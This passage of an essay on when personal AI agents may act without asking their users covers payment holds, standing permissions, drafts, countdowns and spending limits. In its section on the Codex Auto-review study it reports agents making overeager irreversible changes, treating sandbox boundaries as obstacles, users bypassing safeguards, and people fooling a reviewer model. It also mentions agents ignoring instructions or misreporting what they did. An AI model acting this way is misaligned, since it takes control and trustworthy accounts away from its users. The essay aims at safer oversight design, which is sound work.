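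Both companies accept that some alerts will be wrong. OpenAI thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent, and Meta calls its cautious approach "the right starting point". NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If a company sent mistaken alerts about 1% of a million users each week, it would alarm the families or friends of 10,000 people.

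A company can reasonably tolerate more false alarms when it alerts a friend than when it calls the police. A mistaken message to a friend may lead to an awkward conversation, while officers at the door can frighten someone already in distress. Showing a crisis line to a user who doesn't need it does the least harm, so the company can do that on much weaker evidence.

Privacy protects users' safety as well as their dignity. A teenager may be in distress because of the parent who would receive the alert, and people who expect a chatbot to report them may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to it. OpenAI reduces these problems for adults by letting them choose the contact, but this doesn't help people who haven't chosen one. NPR's reporter had never seen the feature mentioned, and when a colleague asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another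 app.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone about their thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

A suicidal person's objection also counts for less than the objection in the blood transfusion case. Many legal systems allow others to restrain her briefly despite her protests, because the crisis may have left her unable to decide for herself. California, for example, lets police officers and certain health professionals place someone in an emergency psychiatric hold for up to 72 hours, but it doesn't give that power to everyone who is worried about her. A personal agent that finds a despairing draft in someone's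 email has no comparable authority. It can respond with care and offer a crisis line, and its maker should have trained people ready to judge whether to do more.

### Pausing a payment

Banks and brokers also have limited powers to protect customers who may object. Since 2018, a rule from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has let firms hold money leaving the account of a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment, if they reasonably believe someone is exploiting the customer financially. Under the 2022 version, a hold can last up to 15 business days, with limited extensions. The firm must review the facts immediately and normally tell the customer within two business days.

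British banks have had a similar power since October 2024. A bank can delay a customer's payment for up to four business days while it investigates, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. It must tell the customer about the delay, usually by the end of the next business day, and cover any resulting interest or charges.

Suppose the man who bought the synthesizer now tries to send $60,000 to a stranger. His bank may hold the payment for a few days, but these rules don't let it move the money into a savings account or pay off his mortgage, even if that would leave him better off. The bank only has to judge whether the payment looks fraudulent, not what he should do with his savings. If it is wrong, he still decides where the money goes and can make the payment later, though the delay can be costly if he was about to complete a house purchase.

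The traveller's agent can't protect her in quite the same way, because it can't stop the airline from selling the last seat. A free hold comes closest, since it keeps the seat available without spending her money. Buying a refundable seat is a new transaction, and exchanging her ticket replaces one transaction with another.

### Conditions that recur

These rules come from different fields, but they share several conditions, as the table shows.

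| Condition | Benevolent intervention | Emergency treatment | Payment hold | OpenAI's alert to a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Often the reasonable ground for acting | Treatment can't wait | The money is about to leave | There is a serious safety concern |
| Reaching the person | The helper must ask if he reasonably can | The patient can't answer | The firm can act first and contact the customer afterwards | The user gets a warning first |
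| A known objection | Defeats it | Defeats it | Doesn't prevent a short delay | An adult can decline to name a contact |
| Limited action | Reasonable steps and expenses | Only what can't wait until she wakes | Delay only | A short notice without the conversation |
| Prompt report | Without undue delay | When the patient can understand | Within a day or two | Before the reviewers decide |

The more drastic the action, the more these exceptions depend on the person being unable to answer. A bank can act before reaching its customer, and even if he objects, because it only delays what he asked for. A surgeon can go much further, but only if the patient can't answer and hasn't refused.

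The requirement of urgency excludes most of the favours an agent might think of. Suppose the agent finds an electricity tariff that would save the traveller $300 a year. Switching her to it isn't urgent, because the tariff will still be available in the morning, when the agent can ask her. This is true even though the agent's prediction that she would benefit may be much more reliable than any forecast about the storm, and she may have no objection to the switch.

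## How can permission be arranged so that an agent need not ask each time?

An agent can ask a user about one electricity tariff without bothering her. But if it finds thirty such ways to help each week and asks about each one, she will probably stop reading the questions. She can avoid most of them by deciding in advance what the agent may do, and some products already let users do part of this.

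### What current products allow

OpenAI's dots treat reading, preparing and acting differently. When a user isn't working with her dot, it looks through the apps she has connected for ways to help. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that the dot uses read-only tools for this. During such a search, it could find the airline's warning in the traveller's inbox, but it couldn't change her booking.

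Reynar also quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed and prepared the invoice without being asked, but it took the only consequential step, sending the invoice, after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves.

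Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI's dots can suggest or complete next steps but ask before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users define what a dot may do on its own, partly through Custom Rules, and that a separate check takes place before it acts.

Much then depends on which actions count as sensitive. ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps, which OpenAI introduced in June 2026, give some idea of how the company draws the line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes list three settings:

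| Setting | Reading from an app | An ordinary change | An important action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Any changes | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Important actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks |

The last setting is the default for these workplace and university accounts. An action is important if it could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Any one of these is enough, so ChatGPT should ask before buying a seat even if it is fully refundable. Administrators can choose a different setting for each app, and so can people with personal accounts.

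OpenAI is stricter about payments. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay without seeing the user's card details. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase requires a security check. A dot paying through Wallet therefore couldn't buy the last seat while the traveller slept, even if she wanted it to. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

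### Why frequent questions stop working

Asking people to approve every purchase protects them only while they read the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked its users for approval too often. By default, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files but can't use the internet. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, and many of its requests are for routine actions such as fetching a web page.

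Some users got tired of this and switched to a mode with no such restrictions. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had each written a rule that allowed any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything because Python is a general programming language. One settings file permanently allowed a command that launches another Codex with its safeguards off. These people worked at an AI company, so teaching users more about AI probably wouldn't solve the problem.

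It is easy to understand why users approve requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 fell outside the sandbox and would each have produced a question to the user. An automatic reviewer refused seven of them. If those seven were the only bad ones, a user who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time, while spending 20 seconds on each question to find them would take four hours.

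OpenAI's Auto-review sends these questions to a separate model, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects before it approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because the model doing the work is under pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user had to read three questions instead of 720.

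Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Artificial cases that it should have refused are a more useful test. It stopped 99.3% of those involving planted commands and 90.3% of those in which the agent was overeager, for example by making an irreversible change. Missing about one overeager action in ten is a lot if the agent attempts many, though a user who no longer reads permission requests would miss them all. Some people also managed to fool the reviewer deliberately, and Trębacz and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee.

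Auto-review would probably help less with a personal agent. About 93% of the actions in the sample stayed in the sandbox, where mistakes do limited harm, but an email to the traveller's boss goes out immediately. The reviewer also compares an action with what the user wanted, so when nobody requested the action, the reviewer needs some other record of what the traveller allows.

### Permission for a kind of action

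A standing permission can supply that record if its category is well chosen. "You may send emails" covers both confirming a dental appointment and resigning from a job. Like the rule about Python, it specifies the tool but not the purpose. "You may confirm appointments I have already agreed to" is much safer. But a user who would need fifty permissions that narrow may well write three broad ones instead.

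The agent can draft some of the rules itself. If the traveller has approved five restaurant confirmations in a row, it could propose a rule that covers only restaurant confirmations. She might have approved those five out of fatigue, so the proposal should list the past requests that the rule would have covered, including any she refused, to help her make this one decision carefully.

A user also needs an easy way to narrow a permission. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review changes to the application itself. After repeated errors, the developer may start reviewing the test code too. If the agent responded by proposing a broader rule the next day, it would be treating the developer's caution as an inconvenience.

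A user can also give an agent permission to act whenever a particular event occurs. According to OpenAI, eligible ChatGPT users can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The traveller could use such a task to check each airline notice against her bookings. Because she chose the trigger, the agent wouldn't have to guess whether she wanted the check.

### Limits on money and time

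A spending limit caps the damage even when the category is badly defined. The traveller should set a total as well as a maximum for each purchase, since an agent that may spend $600 at a time could buy five seats. The payment software should enforce the total, because the agent may forget it, as Yue's agent apparently forgot her instruction to wait. The agent should also not tell sellers its limit, because a seller who knows it may pay $600 has little reason to offer the seat for $400.

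A spending limit needs to be paired with a list of permitted actions, because many serious mistakes cost no money. Exchanging the traveller's ticket might be free but leave her without the direct flight, and a tactless email costs nothing to send.

OpenAI's 2025 rule on scope required an end date, which makes the user reconsider a permission she may have forgotten. But the permission may run out on a night when she needs it. An agent that can see her calendar could avoid this by asking her to renew the permission the day before she travels.

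### Drafts and countdowns

When the agent holds a draft for approval, as in the invoice example, the user gets most of the benefit of its initiative and still makes the decision. Her approval should cover only what she saw. If the fare rises from $400 to $520 before she approves, the agent has to ask again, unless she has already said how large an increase she would accept.

Drafts are also easy to save for a convenient moment. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted work scheduled for their inactive hours even when it needed correcting. So the agent could prepare drafts overnight and present them together in the morning. But if it presents twenty with a single button to approve them all, the user is again approving things unread, so drafts where a mistake would be serious should need separate approval.

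With a countdown, the agent tells the user what it will do and goes ahead unless she cancels. For example, it might write on Monday that it will switch her electricity tariff on Friday. If she ignores the message, the agent switches the tariff, whereas it would do nothing if she ignored a draft.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 actions and the user would want 90 of them. She sees 80% of its messages in time. When she sees one that needs a response, either to approve a wanted action or to cancel an unwanted one, she responds 75% of the time.

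| Arrangement | Wanted actions carried out (of 90) | Unwanted actions carried out (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that needs her approval | 54 | 0 |
| Countdown from when the agent sends the message | 90 | 4 |
| Countdown from when she opens the message | 72 | 2 |

Compared with drafts, the ordinary countdown results in 36 more wanted actions and four more unwanted ones, so it is better if an unwanted action does less than nine times as much harm as missing a wanted one. That is plausible for archiving newsletters but not for writing to her boss. The 75% figure for cancellations may also be too high, because people often leave defaults in place.

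If the countdown starts only when she opens the message, the agent won't treat an unread message as consent. That wouldn't help on the night of the storm, because she wouldn't open the message until the seat was gone.

### Reversible substitutes

Sometimes the agent can take a milder action than the one it planned. It can archive an email instead of deleting it, mark a meeting as tentative instead of accepting it, or hold a seat instead of buying one. A user can permit these milder actions much more freely, but the agent still needs her permission.

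A substitute may be easy on the user because it shifts the burden to other people. Suppose a storm threatens a flight with 150 passengers, and each passenger's agent places free holds on two later seats. The agents then tie up 300 seats, most of which nobody will use. Travellers without agents find the later flights full, and the airline will presumably stop offering free holds. The permission should therefore limit the agent to one hold and require it to release the seat as soon as the traveller has decided.

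### Reports after the fact

The agent can act on small matters and then tell the user what it did. OpenAI added an Activity view to dots on 2 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. A record like this can reveal a pattern that no single action would, such as an agent declining every invitation from the same friend.

A report comes too late to prevent the action it describes, and many users won't read it. If the agent makes the same mistake once a week and the user checks one report in ten, she will take ten weeks on average to find it. So reports alone suit actions that would do little harm even if they went on for months. The software that carries out the actions should also produce the report, because an agent that misunderstood its permission will probably describe what it did as permitted. Each entry should include the cost and the deadline for undoing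 the action.

### Instructions that bind a later self

The man who bought the synthesizer at one in the morning might want to give his agent a permission that he can't withdraw late at night. He could tell the agent during the day to cancel anything over $200 that he orders after midnight, and to ignore his objections until morning. Gamblers in many countries can make a similar arrangement by banning themselves from casinos for a fixed period. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions, often called Ulysses contracts, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

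The difficulty is that the man may later know something he didn't know earlier. If his father falls ill and he needs a $300 train ticket at two in the morning, he would be furious if his agent cancelled it. An exception for emergencies would let him keep the ticket, but when he badly wants a synthesizer, he could call that an emergency too.

He could limit the rule to shops that sell instruments and gadgets, or let his sister lift it by phone. The agent could also delay an order instead of cancelling it, if the shop allows that. These choices leave the agent with less to judge in the middle of the night. He should be free to repeal the rule on any afternoon, effective a day later, and the rule should lapse after a few months unless he renews it. Otherwise he could be bound by an earlier decision he no longer agrees with.

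If a user lets an agent delay a purchase overnight, he can still choose to buy the item the next morning. Letting the agent start things over his later objections, such as moving his spare money into a pension every month whatever he says, would be much riskier.

### A permission for the flight

The traveller can combine several of these arrangements. When she checks in, her agent could show her a draft permission like this one:

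> This permission covers my flight to the conference and ends at noon on Friday. If the airline cancels the flight, or a cancellation looks more likely than not, ring me twice. If I don't answer, ring my husband. If neither of us answers and the later seats will probably sell out before seven, place a free hold on one seat that gets me there before my talk. A connection is fine. If the airline offers no free hold, buy one refundable seat from its own website for up to $____, including fees. Don't cancel or exchange my current ticket. Message me immediately with the price, the refund deadline and the status of my original flight. If I haven't replied an hour before the refund deadline, cancel the new seat only if the plane for my original flight has arrived.

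The price is blank because many travellers would accept whatever figure the agent suggested. Restricting the agent to the airline's own website protects her from a fake cancellation notice that links to a scam site. The last instruction determines what happens if she oversleeps, which she might not have considered until someone asked.

The weakest phrase in the rule is "more likely than not", because the agent makes that forecast itself. She could replace it with a condition she can check afterwards, such as the incoming aircraft not having taken off by midnight. That would make the rule more predictable, but the agent might miss a cancellation that was obvious for some other reason.

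The permission doesn't let the agent cancel the trip because of her fever, book a hotel or accept the video link. If the agent pays through ChatGPT Wallet, it can't follow the instruction to buy a seat, because she would have to wake up and approve the payment. It might still be able to place the free hold.

### Testing an arrangement

A developer can test a standing permission by randomly withholding some of the actions it allows, as Tang and colleagues propose for agents' interventions generally. The software should choose which actions to withhold after the agent has decided to act, so that the developer compares only moments when the agent would have acted.

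Suppose users let an agent pay small bills just before they are due. The agent decides to pay 2,000 bills, and the software blocks 400 of these payments at random. Users have agreed to the trial, and the developer refunds any late fees it causes. If users pay 8% of the blocked bills late, and 1% of the agent's payments arrive late, the agent prevents about seven late payments per 100 bills. Users would have paid 92 of every 100 bills on time without the agent. It still saves them the trouble of paying those bills, but someone who looked only at the 1,600 completed payments would overestimate the benefit.

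Some weeks later, the developer can ask users whether they endorse the payments the agent made. The developer should also describe the blocked payments to the users affected and ask whether they would have wanted them. Because the software chose at random which payments to block, users should welcome both groups equally. If they endorse 95% of the completed payments but would have wanted only 75% of the blocked ones, some of the approval probably comes from the payments having already happened.

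Blocking single actions can miss lasting effects on trust. Oh and colleagues found that participants' trust didn't necessarily recover when an agent that had gone too far went back to behaving as they wanted. A mistake in the first week could therefore affect how a user judges good actions in the fifth week. To compare drafts with countdowns, for example, the developer should assign each user to one arrangement for several months and keep following her after the first mistake.

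The developer can measure approval fatigue directly if users agree to that too. The software could occasionally show a test request that anyone reading it would refuse, such as a payment to a stranger, and not carry it out even if the user approves. If users approve 30% of these requests, their approval of real payments offers much less protection than it seems to.

Language models are a poor substitute for asking users how much they trust an agent. When Oh and colleagues had models rate this trust for simulated users, the ratings depended mostly on the quality of the agent's work and changed relatively little when the agent went further than the user wanted. A developer who relied on such ratings could score an agent highly for excellent work that its users had not allowed.
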